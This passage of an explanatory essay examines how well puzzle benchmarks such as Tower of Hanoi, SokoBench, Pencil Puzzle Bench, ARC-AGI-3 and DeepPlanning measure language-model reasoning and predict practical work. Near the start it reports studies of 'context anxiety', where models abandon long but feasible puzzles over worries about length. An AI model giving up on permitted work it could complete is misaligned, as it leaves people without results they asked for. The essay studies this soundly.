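| DeepSeek-R1 | 66.3% | 33.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 41.6% | 58.4% |
| o4-mini | 19.7% | 80.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.7% | 89.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.1% | 94.9% |

The first two models, which were central to the Apple study, gave up on nearly all of the hardest puzzles, although the solutions would have fitted within their limits. This supports Goedecke's explanation for those models. It doesn't settle what happened at eight disks, because the percentages combine all the sizes, and a model is more likely to give up on 4,095 moves than on 255. The Apple study also found many illegal moves.

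Claude Sonnet 4.5, a successor to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, gave up in only about a tenth of its failures. It usually attempted the solution and made a mistake. Giving up on long answers therefore does little to explain why later models still generally struggled with the largest puzzles.

Igbinedion and colleagues call the habit of giving up "context anxiety" and think it comes partly from misjudging how long the solution is. After each answer, they asked the model how many tokens the solution had required. Models whose traces expressed concern about length overestimated by about 24 per cent, and the others underestimated by 19 per cent. Because the researchers asked only afterwards, the estimates may reflect the decision to give up more than they explain it.

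They also trained a model further on successful solutions whose traces contained no such worries. This cut the habit by more than half and improved accuracy. Some of the gain could have come from practice on the same kind of puzzle, but training on all the correct solutions, including those with worries in the traces, helped less. At least part of the poor performance on Tower of Hanoi therefore came from a habit that developers could change.

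None of these studies reports a model that reliably writes out the solution for twelve disks. Meyerson and colleagues produced a twenty-disk solution, but it doesn't count here because a program kept track of the position and the model supplied one move at a time.

### The newest models and repeated attempts

Models released in late 2026 don't seem to have published scores on either puzzle. This gap matters because the models in the studies above are several generations old, and AI systems proved major mathematical results that year. Researchers may have lost interest in testing models on puzzles that the models can write a program to solve in seconds.

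The closest evidence is from *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026), which tested two more recent models, Sol 5.6 and Claude Opus 4.8, on unfamiliar problems that require many steps of deterministic computation. At a depth of 15, Sol solved all ten problems and Opus solved six. At a depth of 127, each solved only 3 out of 100 without tools. With tools, Sol solved 50 out of 50 and Opus solved 49. The pattern resembles the Apple results, so it is plausible that models of this generation would still fail at some size of Tower of Hanoi if they had to write out every move. The results don't show what that size would be, and the problems differ from Tower of Hanoi, whose method the models already know.

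A high score on a single attempt is also weaker evidence of mastery than it seems. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) collected 544 questions that people find easy and grouped them into sets of four close variants. The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single attempt, but their average fell to 85.8 per cent when they had to succeed consistently across repeated attempts and variants. Most of the wrong answers involved reading images, so these figures don't apply to text puzzles.

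A model that is right 97 per cent of the time will get four independent questions right in a row about 89 per cent of the time, so occasional slips would produce a fall of roughly this size. By the same calculation, o1-preview, which solved 97.8 per cent of small blocks world problems, would have about an even chance of solving 30 in a row.

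## Whether harder puzzles restore the test

When the leading models solve nearly every problem in a set, researchers can make the problems bigger or switch to another kind of puzzle. In 2026 they did both. The new tests are hard in different ways, so a low score means different things on different tests. Some require planning (working out which step has to come before which). Others mostly require bookkeeping (keeping an accurate record of the position) or endurance (getting through a long answer without a slip).

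### Longer answers

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes around a small warehouse onto marked squares. Boxes can't be pulled, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. *SokoBench* (Monti, Nicolini and colleagues, 2026) removes almost all of this difficulty. Each puzzle is a corridor one square wide, with the player at one end, the goal at the other and a single box in between. The only solution is to keep walking in the same direction until the box reaches the goal. The corridors are 5 to 100 squares long, in steps of five, and each length appears in four orientations, making 80 maps.

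DeepSeek-R1, GPT-5-mini and GPT-oss-120B (an OpenAI model that anyone can download) each tried every map eight times. Their accuracy fell once the solution needed more than about 25 moves, and in the longest corridors they failed almost completely. Monti and colleagues suggest that this decline reveals "a fundamental constraint on forward planning capacity".

That conclusion is odd, because the puzzle requires no planning. The solver only has to read off the length of the corridor and write the same letter that many times. Later in the paper, Monti and colleagues give a more convincing explanation: the models miscount. The map is a long row of identical characters, and a small chance of losing count at each square adds up over a long corridor, as slips do in Tower of Hanoi.

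Monti and colleagues' second experiment also suggests that the difficulty lies in counting. They gave GPT-5-mini a classical planner and a finished PDDL domain file, so the model only had to describe the map in a task file and the planner would find the moves. Accuracy improved only modestly. GPT-5-mini made a syntax error in seven of 320 attempts. More often, it wrote a valid file that described the wrong map, and the resulting plan stopped short of the goal. The planner did all the planning, so something else must have held the model back, though Monti and colleagues see the small gain as a sign of limits in the models' architecture. The model also did worse on vertical corridors, where the map is mostly line breaks, which again suggests trouble reading the map.

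SokoBench bears on the dispute over "reasoning effort". The Apple study's models wrote shorter traces near the point of collapse, but in SokoBench the traces kept getting longer as the corridors did, and no model declined the task. Many failed traces repeated the same step until they hit the token limit. SokoBench therefore tests mostly whether a model can keep track of its place, and partly whether it can do so over a long sequence. Monti and colleagues call it mainly a sanity check and accept that the results may not carry over to richer problems. All three models date from 2025, so the 25-move figure describes that generation.

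Utsho and colleagues used a wider range of puzzles as well as harder ones. Alongside Tower of Hanoi, River Crossing and Checker Jumping, their nine puzzles include Sudoku, Rubik's Cube, measuring water with jugs, and sums in which letters stand for digits. Each has its own difficulty setting. Adding a disk to Tower of Hanoi lengthens a solution that is already easy to find, whereas adding a condition to a logic puzzle can make the solution harder to find without making it longer. The nine settings therefore don't all control the same kind of difficulty, which may partly explain why models that improved on one family of puzzles didn't improve on the others.

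Utsho and colleagues also propose a definition of the collapse threshold. If λ is the difficulty setting and Acc(λ) is the success rate, the threshold is

λ* = the value of λ at which |dAcc/dλ| is greatest,

or in words, the point where the score falls fastest. The trouble is that every falling curve has a steepest point somewhere, so the formula gives a threshold even for a model that declines gradually.

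The answer also depends on what goes on the horizontal axis. Take the earlier example of a model that gets each Tower of Hanoi move right with probability p. A little calculus shows that its score on N disks, p^(2^N − 1), falls fastest when

2^N = 1 / (−ln p).

That puts the threshold between six and seven disks if p is 0.99, and at about ten if p is 0.999. The score at the threshold is about 37 per cent in both cases. If the researcher plots the same scores against the number of moves, the curve is steepest at zero moves, which makes zero the "threshold".

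The six models in the study range from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 Pro. Google and OpenAI have since released Gemini 4 and GPT-6.2, so the levels at which the older models failed are mostly of historical interest.

### Puzzles that need more search

Sudoku is the best known of the pencil puzzles, a large family in which the solver fills cells, shades them or draws a loop according to a few rules. These puzzles have no simple solving routine like the one for Tower of Hanoi. The solver has to combine clues and sometimes follow a guess until it leads to a contradiction.

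*Pencil Puzzle Bench* (Waugh, 2026) uses 300 pencil puzzles, 15 from each of 20 varieties, chosen from a collection of more than 62,000. A conventional solver confirmed that each has exactly one solution. The puzzles come from an online community that considers it bad manners to post solutions, so models are unlikely to have seen the answers.

Waugh tested 51 models. When they had to give the whole solution in one reply, the best were Claude Opus 4.6, which solved 27.3 per cent of the puzzles, and GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting, which solved 27.0 per cent. With reasoning switched off, GPT-5.2 solved one puzzle in 300.

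In another version of the test, a model could make moves one at a time and ask a checker which rules the current board broke. On 84 puzzles that it tried both ways, GPT-5.2 solved 20.2 per cent in a single reply and 56.0 per cent with the checker. The checker doesn't suggest moves, but the model can use it to catch a bad guess and take it back before building on it. Many of the failures in single replies must have come from mistakes that the model could correct once it knew about them.

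This version also requires much more endurance. The median attempt took 29 turns, and the longest took 1,221 turns and more than 14 hours. Timeouts and other technical faults affected 28 to 40 per cent of GPT-5.2's runs, depending on the set of puzzles, so some of its remaining failures may not have been caused by poor reasoning.

Waugh also looked at what makes a puzzle hard for models. The number of moves explained only about 9 per cent of the variation in difficulty, while how far the solution could be compressed explained about 38 per cent. Regular solutions compress well. The million moves for a twenty-disk Tower of Hanoi reduce to a few lines of instructions, but an irregular pattern of shaded cells does not. This supports the earlier point that solution length is a poor guide to difficulty, though well over half the variation remains unexplained.

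Pencil Puzzle Bench restores difficulty by requiring search rather than longer solutions. But it moves away from planning, since a solver can fill in the cells of a Sudoku in any order. The scores are from early 2026, and OpenAI has since replaced GPT-5.2 several times.

### Questions about parts of a plan

A test can also be made harder without requiring whole plans. *ACPBench Hard* (Kokel, Katz and colleagues, 2026) asks questions that a planner has to answer while making a plan, such as which actions are possible in a given state. At the start of the Sussman anomaly, for example, the possible actions are unstacking C from A and picking up B. The models write their own answers instead of choosing from a list, and each type of question has its own validator to mark them.

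With a few exceptions, the models scored below 65 per cent. Kokel and colleagues conclude that the models can't even reliably identify the possible actions and are still far from reasoning dependably about planning.

Plan length can't explain these failures, because the questions don't ask for long plans. Naming the possible actions is pure bookkeeping, since the solver only has to compare each action's preconditions with the current facts. The result is therefore hard to reconcile with the tests on whole plans. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of 360 competition-style problems in those tests, which it could hardly have done if it often misjudged which actions were possible.

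The models Kokel and colleagues tested may have been weaker. Listing every legal move may also be harder than choosing a good one, because a complete list gives more room for mistakes. A chess player can find a good move without listing all the others. ACPBench Hard is useful for locating a weakness that doesn't show up in a whole-plan score, but a low score on it doesn't show that a model can't plan.

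### Inspecting the reasoning

*Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 21 grid puzzles from a collection by the programmer Simon Tatham. The table shows the percentage of puzzles each model solved at four levels of difficulty.

| Model | Trivial | Human easy | Human normal | Human hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 83.8 | 69.5 | 58.1 | 5.7 |
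| DeepSeek V3.2 | 77.1 | 53.3 | 44.8 | 0.0 |
| Kimi K2 | 77.1 | 56.2 | 41.0 | 1.0 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 69.5 | 44.8 | 21.0 | 0.0 |

The last column barely separates the models, and a score of zero doesn't reveal whether a model nearly succeeded or was lost from the start. Berdoz and colleagues therefore also examine the traces. They split each trace into single claims, such as "the cell at row 3 and column 4 is 9", and a program checks the claims against the puzzle. A language model then works out which claims follow from which. The result is a network of claims and inferences, from which the researchers calculate how focused the reasoning was:

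efficiency = (log V − H) / (log V − log C).

Here V is the number of claims in the network, C is the fewest needed to state the solution, and H is the entropy of the reasoning, which measures how widely it spreads over the claims. The efficiency is 0 when the reasoning spreads evenly over all V claims (H = log V) and 1 when it spreads evenly over only C of them (H = log C). Suppose a network has 200 claims, the solution takes 20 to state, and the reasoning has the same entropy as an even spread over 50 claims. The efficiency is then log 4 / log 10, or about 0.6.

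Efficiency did not correlate significantly with trace length. More efficient traces contained a larger share of correct claims, and their first mistake came later in the chain of inferences. Longer traces mostly contained more rechecking. In one example, Qwen 3 solved the same puzzle twice, once quite directly and once by a scattered route, and both solutions would get the same final score.

This method separates search from checking better than a token count does. But it still measures text, and if Kambhampati is right about traces, a tidy network may not show how the model found its answer. The method also needs a readable trace, so the analysis covers only the open models and leaves out GPT-5, which did best. GPT-5 was more than a year old by late 2026.

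### Rules that the solver has to discover

In every test so far, the prompt contains the rules. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the third in a series of tests that the AI researcher François Chollet began, instead has the solver play a set of small video games without instructions or a stated goal. According to *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the model sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured squares and a list of permitted actions at each step. It has to work out both the rules and the goal by trying actions and watching what changes.

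The organisers tested the games on about 500 members of the public before the launch, and people could solve every game. A model's score depends on how many actions it takes on each level compared with the median person who completed it. A score of 100 per cent means the model finished every level in no more actions than the median person.

ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, when the best score was 0.51 per cent. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.78 per cent in July, and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16 per cent later that month. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported a score of 99.9 per cent for that model. By late November, ARC Prize's *Results* page listed GPT-6.2 at 100 per cent, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09 per cent and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72 per cent.

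Part of this rise came from a change in the harness, the software around the model. In ARC Prize's standard harness, a model keeps only the notes it writes. Another harness preserves the model's earlier reasoning between moves and condenses the history when it gets long. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had shown in July how much these features helped GPT-5.6 Sol. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports similar gaps for newer models.

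| Model | Own notes only | Earlier reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The highest score with only the model's own notes was 81.2 per cent, by Claude Fable 5.2.

GPT-6 Astra's results at different reasoning settings help explain the gap. With only its own notes, it scored between 17.5 and 62.7 per cent. With its earlier reasoning preserved, it scored at least 96.7 per cent at every setting, including the one with no reasoning effort. The model could evidently discover the rules and plan with them, but in the standard harness it lacked a good enough record of what it had already learned. Much of the remaining difficulty, even in a test of discovery, was therefore in keeping track of information.

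Which harness is fair depends on the question being asked. According to The Decoder, Chollet accepts general settings that every customer can use, but not software built for this test. This rule excludes the harness by Zeng and colleagues, in which a model writes a program that imitates the game, tests its predictions against what happens, and uses the program to plan. In July, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 scored about 99 per cent with it on the public games, but the leaderboard uses a separate, semi-private set.

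GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, although ARC Prize had expected models to need more actions than people even after they learned to finish the games. The test no longer separates the leading models well, though many smaller ones still score below 6 per cent. ARC Prize also notes that the games have fixed mechanics and definite goals, unlike much of the real world. Its next test, planned for early 2027, is meant to measure the ability to invent new ideas.

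### Scores without a fixed ceiling

Another way to avoid saturation is to keep rewarding better solutions, with no known limit on how good they can get. *TIS-100* is a computer game in which the player programs a grid of twelve tiny processors, each with room for 15 lines of code. Even multiplying two numbers takes some ingenuity. The game counts a program's cycles, processors and instructions, and players have spent ten years trying to lower these numbers.

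Wincon's *TIS-100 Bench* (2026) gave 16 models the manual and 55 puzzles, with 10 to 45 minutes per puzzle. The models couldn't see the players' records. A program earned a "new frontier point" if no player's program equalled or beat it on cycles, processors and instructions all at once. Suppose the best known program uses 100 cycles, 5 processors and 20 instructions. One that uses 90 cycles, 6 processors and 25 instructions would qualify because it is faster, though larger.

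The models found 133 such points, spread over 18 of the 55 puzzles, and set three outright speed records. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both solved all 55 puzzles, so counting solutions could not separate them, and the open-ended scores didn't clearly separate them either. Each found new points on 11 puzzles. Opus 5.5 found more points in total, 72 against 32, but GPT-6 Astra came slightly closer to the players' records on average, by a margin that could be due to chance.

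Further down the ranking, the extra scores did add information, since solving a puzzle and improving a solution are evidently different skills. Gemini 3.8 Flash solved 53 puzzles but found new points on only one, while Claude Fable 5.1 solved 52 and found new points on five.

These puzzles involve planning, since the processors have to wait for one another to exchange values. They also test programming skill and, because of the time limit, speed. Players improved most of the models' programs within days, so later models will face stronger records. The players' leaderboard was public, so the first 16 models may have seen record programs in training, and later models may too. GPT-6.2 came out within weeks of Wincon publishing the ranking, so the results were already a generation behind.

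### What failure at some size proves

Any system with a finite memory and a non-zero error rate will fail at some puzzle size, and so will any person. If researchers add disks whenever models catch up, they are therefore certain to find a failure eventually. Because that failure was certain in advance, it can't be evidence of a limit on reasoning.

Defenders of the tests can accept this and reply that the useful information is in how the score declines. Utsho and colleagues make a version of this reply their central hypothesis. They argue that a model that applies an algorithm should get worse gradually as problems grow, while one that matches patterns should collapse abruptly.

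Their own formula for Tower of Hanoi undermines this. They note that a constant error rate per move also leads to a "sharp collapse", and a model with such an error rate may be applying the algorithm throughout, with occasional slips.

The drop in a model's score as puzzles get larger is more informative when researchers compare it with the drop that a constant error rate per step would predict. If the score falls much faster than that, something about the larger problem makes each step harder.

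The study of tool use and deep computation described earlier allows a rough comparison of this kind. Without tools, Sol 5.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 each solved 3 out of 100 problems at a depth of 127. If each level of depth is one step and the error rate per step is constant, both should have solved about 66 per cent at a depth of 15. Opus solved six out of ten, which fits the prediction. Sol solved all ten, which would happen only about one time in sixty at a 66 per cent success rate. Sol's error rate per step therefore seems to have risen with depth, but each model was tested on only ten problems at the smaller depth, so the difference between them could be chance.

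In SokoBench, GPT-5-mini did unusually well on corridors of about 50 squares. A constant chance of miscounting could never make a longer corridor easier, so something else must be involved. Monti and colleagues suspect memorisation but can't check.

This requires a difficulty scale with known steps. The scores in Berdoz and colleagues' table drop steeply between "human normal" and "human hard", but nobody can say whether that increase in difficulty is twice or ten times as large as the previous one. The test also requires many attempts at each size. Utsho and colleagues record a pass or a fail at each level, which shows where a model first fails but not how its success rate changes with difficulty.

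Changing the test conditions while keeping the puzzle size fixed is often a better way to identify what a model is missing than adding steps. Waugh's checker nearly tripled GPT-5.2's score on the same puzzles, and preserving earlier reasoning raised GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 from 62.7 to 99.9 per cent.

Researchers can also use people to decide how large a puzzle should be. The objection about endlessly enlarging puzzles has little force against ARC-AGI-3, because ordinary people could solve every game in it and the organisers had fixed the difficulty before any model tried. The models' scores of below 1 per cent in March 2026 were therefore more meaningful than a failure at some arbitrary number of disks. However, the leading models reached the human baseline in less than six months.

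## Whether puzzle scores predict performance on practical tasks

A company that wants a model to schedule its deliveries might look at blocks world scores, because both tasks depend on doing things in the right order. Sceptics think the two tasks have too little else in common for the scores to help. Researchers can check by giving the same models a puzzle and a practical task, but the results are easy to misread because newer models are better than older ones at nearly everything, so almost any two tests will rank a mix of old and new models similarly.

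### Separating a puzzle score from general ability

To be useful, a puzzle score must improve on predictions of practical task performance based on a model's general ability alone. The table illustrates this with invented scores out of 100 for six invented models, grouped in pairs with the same general ability.

| Invented model | General ability | Blocks world | Organising an office move | Reorganising a program |
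|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 20 | 30 | 25 |
| B | 40 | 40 | 30 | 35 |
| C | 60 | 50 | 50 | 45 |
| D | 60 | 70 | 50 | 55 |
| E | 80 | 80 | 70 | 65 |
| F | 80 | 100 | 70 | 75 |

Blocks world scores have a correlation of 0.93 with scores on the office move and almost 1 with scores on the program, where 1 is a perfect match. The correlation with the office move comes entirely from general ability. B scores twice as high as A on blocks world but no higher on the office move, and the other two pairs show the same pattern. On the program, the model that is better at blocks world scores ten points higher in every pair, so the puzzle score helps predict performance on that task.

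With real data, researchers would usually fit an equation such as

practical score = a + b × general ability + c × puzzle score

and check whether c differs from zero. In the invented figures, c is 0 for the office move and 0.5 for the program.

Real scores are noisier, so the calculation needs many more than six models, and models from one developer are too alike to count as fully separate cases. General ability has to be measured with tests other than the two being compared. Because that measure will be imperfect, a puzzle score can seem to add information when it only reflects some general ability that the other tests missed.

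Nobody seems to have published this calculation for blocks world or Tower of Hanoi. The studies that do exist answer parts of the question.

### How many abilities the scores reflect

Factor analysis estimates how many underlying quantities, or factors, would explain why scores on different tests rise and fall together. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, applied it to the scores of 156 models on ten standard benchmarks. A single factor accounted for 75 per cent of the variation. Each benchmark had a correlation of more than 0.76 with that factor, so the factor explains at least 58 per cent (0.76 squared) of the variation on each benchmark. *Danoliteracy of Generative Large Language Models* (2024) also reports 75 per cent, for eight tests in Danish.

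Other analyses find more factors. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023) finds three, roughly comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) uses four, though some of them correlate above 0.5 with one another. The number of factors depends on the method and on which tests and models are included. If the sample ranges from very weak to very strong models, the gap between them can hide other differences and leave one dominant factor.

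The ten benchmarks did not include blocks world or Tower of Hanoi, but Haznitrama and colleagues also gave ten models three puzzle-like tests from psychology. The models had to complete a grid of patterns, search boxes for hidden tokens without reopening the empty ones, and sort cards by a rule that changed without warning. Their combined score on the three tests had a correlation of 0.86 with their average on standard benchmarks. With only ten models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.97. If it is near the top of that range, the puzzles add little to what standard benchmarks already show.

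The picture version of the pattern grids was an exception. It had almost no correlation with the general average (0.09) but a strong one (0.87) with ARC-AGI-2, the predecessor of ARC-AGI-3. That result comes from only six models, and ARC-AGI-2 is itself a set of abstract visual puzzles, not practical work. A similar result with a practical task and more models would show that a puzzle adds information. The researchers also paired the box search with a long reading task, and the card sorting with a test of switching between tasks, because each pair seemed to need the same ability. The correlations were 0.43 and 0.24. With only ten models, neither can be distinguished from zero.

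### Puzzles and practical benchmarks in the same models

*General Modular Harness for LLM Agents in Multi-Turn Gaming Environments* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) compared eight models' scores on four puzzle games with their scores on 20 benchmarks. Sokoban scores correlated strongly with scores in mathematics and coding. The three models that write no reasoning trace, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick, all scored zero on Sokoban, while the five reasoning models all scored above zero. Since reasoning models are also better at mathematics and coding, this division alone could produce much of the correlation.

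The most relevant study is *PACE* (Song, Sutawika and colleagues, 2026), which predicts models' scores on expensive practical benchmarks from their answers to cheaper questions. For each practical benchmark, the researchers searched 19 cheaper tests with almost 60,000 questions between them, kept the 100 most informative questions, and fitted an equation to the results. To check the method, they left out one of their 14 models, repeated the procedure with the other 13, and predicted the missing model's score. The predictions were off by 3.8 percentage points on average. Given two models, the method picked the better one about 84 per cent of the time.

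PlanBench was one of the 19 tests and supplied about 7 per cent of the questions in the pool.

| Practical benchmark | What the model does | PlanBench questions among the 100 |
|---|---|---|
| SWT-Bench | Writes tests that expose a reported bug | 56 |
| GAIA | Answers questions using the web and other tools | 37 |
| SWE-bench Multimodal | Fixes bugs whose reports include images | 22 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixes reported bugs in real software | 7 |

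Song and colleagues conclude that the chains of planning and checking in PlanBench carry over to most kinds of agent work. Their work is the best evidence that a puzzle benchmark is informative about practical tasks, but the counts could have other explanations.

For SWE-bench Verified, 63 of the 100 questions came from two tests of reading images and web pages, although the task involves only text. Song and colleagues explain that those questions sharply separate the leading models. PlanBench questions may have been chosen for the same reason, since they are hard enough to tell strong models apart and many older tests are not. The selection also considered the size of each correlation but not its direction, so some of the chosen questions could be ones that better models tend to get wrong.

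Many of the 60,000 questions will also match the practical scores by chance, because if each is marked right or wrong, 13 models can produce only 8,192 patterns of answers. Leaving out a model protects the overall prediction from these chance matches, but not the count for any one test. The study also does not hold general ability constant, so it can't show whether PlanBench would still help once a model's other scores were known.

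In contrast, *APTBench* (2025) compares five tests of knowledge, coding and mathematics with four agent benchmarks and reports that most of the correlations are weak and negative. The models may have been close in general ability, so that the remaining differences came from what each developer had concentrated on. Another possible explanation is that average scores on old benchmarks bunch near the top, whereas Song and colleagues picked the individual questions that still separated models. In either case, a correlation found in one group of models may not hold in another.

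*On the Measure of a Model* (2025) finds that the ARC-AGI puzzles rank models differently from LMArena, a site where people vote for whichever of two models' answers they prefer. Voters may reward tone and layout as well as substance, so the mismatch is only weak evidence that the puzzles fail to predict useful work.

### Travel and shopping plans

It is fairer to compare a planning puzzle with a practical task that also requires planning. *DeepPlanning* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark built at Alibaba, has 120 travel tasks, each in Chinese and English, and 120 shopping tasks. A traveller might want a three-star hotel with a washing machine and a flight after seven in the morning. The model has to find the details by calling search functions, then write an itinerary timed to the minute, with a budget. Some difficulties are not stated in the request, such as a museum that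 is closed on the planned day or a flight with too few seats. In the shopping tasks, a more expensive item can lower the total because it qualifies for a coupon.

These tasks have several features that blocks world lacks, including missing information and limits on the plan as a whole, and a program can still score the result. Two older tests are less useful for the comparison. TravelPlanner's plans are by the day instead of the minute, and users found faulty reference answers in Natural Plan in 2025. No study seems to have run the same set of models on blocks world and all three practical tests.

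In January 2026, GPT-5.2 at its high reasoning setting had the best result, with 35.0 per cent of its travel plans and 54.2 per cent of its shopping baskets entirely correct. Developers have since replaced most of the models in the study. GPT-5.2 did much better on individual requirements for travel plans, passing 88.5 per cent of the eight general checks, such as opening hours and correct costs, and meeting all the traveller's own requirements in 83.3 per cent of cases. If the traveller's requirements are counted as a ninth check and all nine are assumed to be independent, it would pass them all about 31 per cent of the time, which is close to the actual 35 per cent. All-or-nothing marking therefore lowers scores on travel plans much as it does on Tower of Hanoi solutions, because a single error fails the whole answer.

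Three of the models also took part in the large blocks world comparison by Corrêa and colleagues:

| Model | Blocks world (of 45) | Eight planning domains (of 360) | Correct travel plans | Correct shopping baskets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 35 | 233 | 0.7% | 45.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28 | 161 | 3.2% | 30.8% |
| GPT-5 | 21 | 205 | 18.9% | 44.2% |

The three models rank in the reverse order on blocks world and travel, and in the same order on all eight domains together as on shopping. Both patterns are weak evidence, because three models can be ranked in only six ways, so a given match or reversal happens by chance one time in six. The reasoning settings may also have differed between the studies. But Gemini 3 Pro solved most of the blocks world problems, some with hundreds of blocks, and almost never produced a correct travel plan, so a high blocks world score does not guarantee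 success on a practical task.

A model can also do well on one of the two practical tests and badly on the other. Gemini 3 Flash came second on shopping, with 51.7 per cent, but got only 5.9 per cent of its travel plans right. If scores on one practical planning task don't predict scores on another, a puzzle score is unlikely to predict practical planning in general.

Comparing a model with itself removes some of these problems. With reasoning switched off, GPT-5.2 averaged 4.5 per cent on DeepPlanning, against 44.6 per cent at the high setting. On Waugh's pencil puzzles, the same change raised its score from one puzzle in 300 to 27 per cent. The network is the same in both modes, so differences in basic knowledge can't explain the gains. The puzzle result alone would have correctly suggested a large gain on DeepPlanning's travel and shopping tasks. But the reasoning trace also helps with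 many other tasks, so this comparison doesn't isolate planning.

### From one puzzle to another

If blocks world measured general planning ability, scores on it should at least predict success on other planning puzzles. *On The Planning Abilities of OpenAI's o1 Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested three older OpenAI models on ten problems in each of six domains.

| Domain | GPT-4 | o1-mini | o1-preview |
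|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks world | 40% | 60% | 100% |
| Grippers (robots carrying balls between rooms) | 70% | 80% | 90% |
| Tyreworld (changing tyres) | 10% | 20% | 100% |
| Barman (mixing cocktails) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Floortile (painting a floor) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Termes (building structures) | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The models rank in the same order wherever their scores differ, so blocks world was a good guide to which model was best, but not to whether that model would succeed in other domains. o1-preview had a perfect score on blocks world and failed every problem in three other domains. In Barman, which has more rules to remember about hands, glasses and ingredients, it broke the rules on all ten problems. The ranking is enough for a buyer choosing between models, but someone deciding whether to let a model act unsupervised needs to know how often it will succeed.

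Even the ranking of models can change from one puzzle game to another. *PuzzleJAX* (2025) covers 12 puzzle games, and no model is best at all of them. The model o3-mini won every sliding-tile game it played but only half of its games of basic Sokoban.

### Construct validity

Psychologists have long had to justify tests of things they can't observe directly, such as intelligence. A test has construct validity if its scores are good evidence about the ability it is supposed to measure. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) distinguishes three accounts of what construct validity involves.

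Under one account of test validity, an ability is defined by its relations to other abilities, and a test is valid if its scores correlate with other scores as the theory predicts. Blocks world scores should then correlate more strongly with scores on other ordering tasks than with, for example, vocabulary scores. Under a second account, a test is valid if the evidence supports a particular interpretation and use of its scores. Under a third, the ability must exist and cause the scores.

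The choice of account affects how puzzle scores should be interpreted. Suppose blocks world scores predict performance on delivery scheduling only because both tasks depend on general ability. A company with no other information could still use the scores to choose a model, which may be enough under the second account. But the scores would not be evidence of a separate planning ability, which the first and third accounts require.

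For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 reviewers read 445 articles that introduced language-model benchmarks at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Of these articles, 53.4 per cent offered evidence of construct validity, and 31.2 per cent compared the benchmark with a more realistic setting. Fewer than 10 per cent used complete real-world tasks, and only 16.0 per cent used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty when comparing models. The figures are approximate because the reviewers had to make judgements, and a second reading of 46 papers produced only moderate agreement.

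Like many other benchmarks, then, puzzle tests lack evidence that their scores predict performance on practical work. They avoid some of the faults on Bean and colleagues' list, since researchers can generate new problems and check every answer. They are weaker as support for claims about broader abilities. Bean and colleagues make a similar criticism of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They consider it a generally valid measure of school mathematics, but want more explanation when people treat it as a measure of logical reasoning. A blocks world score clearly measures performance on blocks world, but there is room for doubt when a paper calls the result "planning" or "generalizable reasoning".

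They also point out that questions from an exam taken without calculators have convenient numbers, so good results may not extend to questions with awkward numbers. The Apple study's blocks world problems have a similar weakness because they all followed one pattern.

### Good programmers that failed at eight disks

In early 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost never solved Tower of Hanoi with eight disks. Chan pointed out that models around that time could often complete programming tasks that take a person an hour. Anyone who had used the puzzle to judge whether such models could be useful programmers would have wrongly concluded that they could not.

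This case is weaker evidence against puzzle benchmarks than it seems. Programming agents can test their code and try again, so the difference in results may come from the test conditions rather than from separate abilities. The models that scored best on Tower of Hanoi may also have been the best programmers, even though all of them failed at eight or nine disks. No study seems to have checked this for the models of 2025.

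### Humanity's First Exam

Models can also fail simple questions while helping with much harder work. Kelly and colleagues at Google DeepMind note that by late 2026, AI had helped make formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Yet on Humanity's First Exam, which they published that November, leading models still made mistakes that most people would avoid. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of the mugs in front have no steam rising from them.

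The five best models each got at least one right answer in each of the 136 families of four variants in Humanity's First Exam. When every answer had to be right, their scores ranged from 80.5 to 92.4 per cent. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra had the top score. Across all 18 models, the gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding every time ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

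The two measures together help to show what kind of failure this is. If a model is right with probability p on each of four independent attempts, then

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)⁴

chance of four successes = p⁴.

If a model has an independent 97 per cent chance of solving each variant of a puzzle, it will solve at least one variant in almost exactly 100 per cent of families and every variant in about 89 per cent. A model that always fails 3 per cent of the families and never fails the rest would score 97 per cent on both measures. The best models' results are much closer to the first case, so most of their mistakes are probably lapses rather than inability. A model could still be unable to solve a particular variant, because the first measure counts a family as solved if the model succeeds on any other variant in it.

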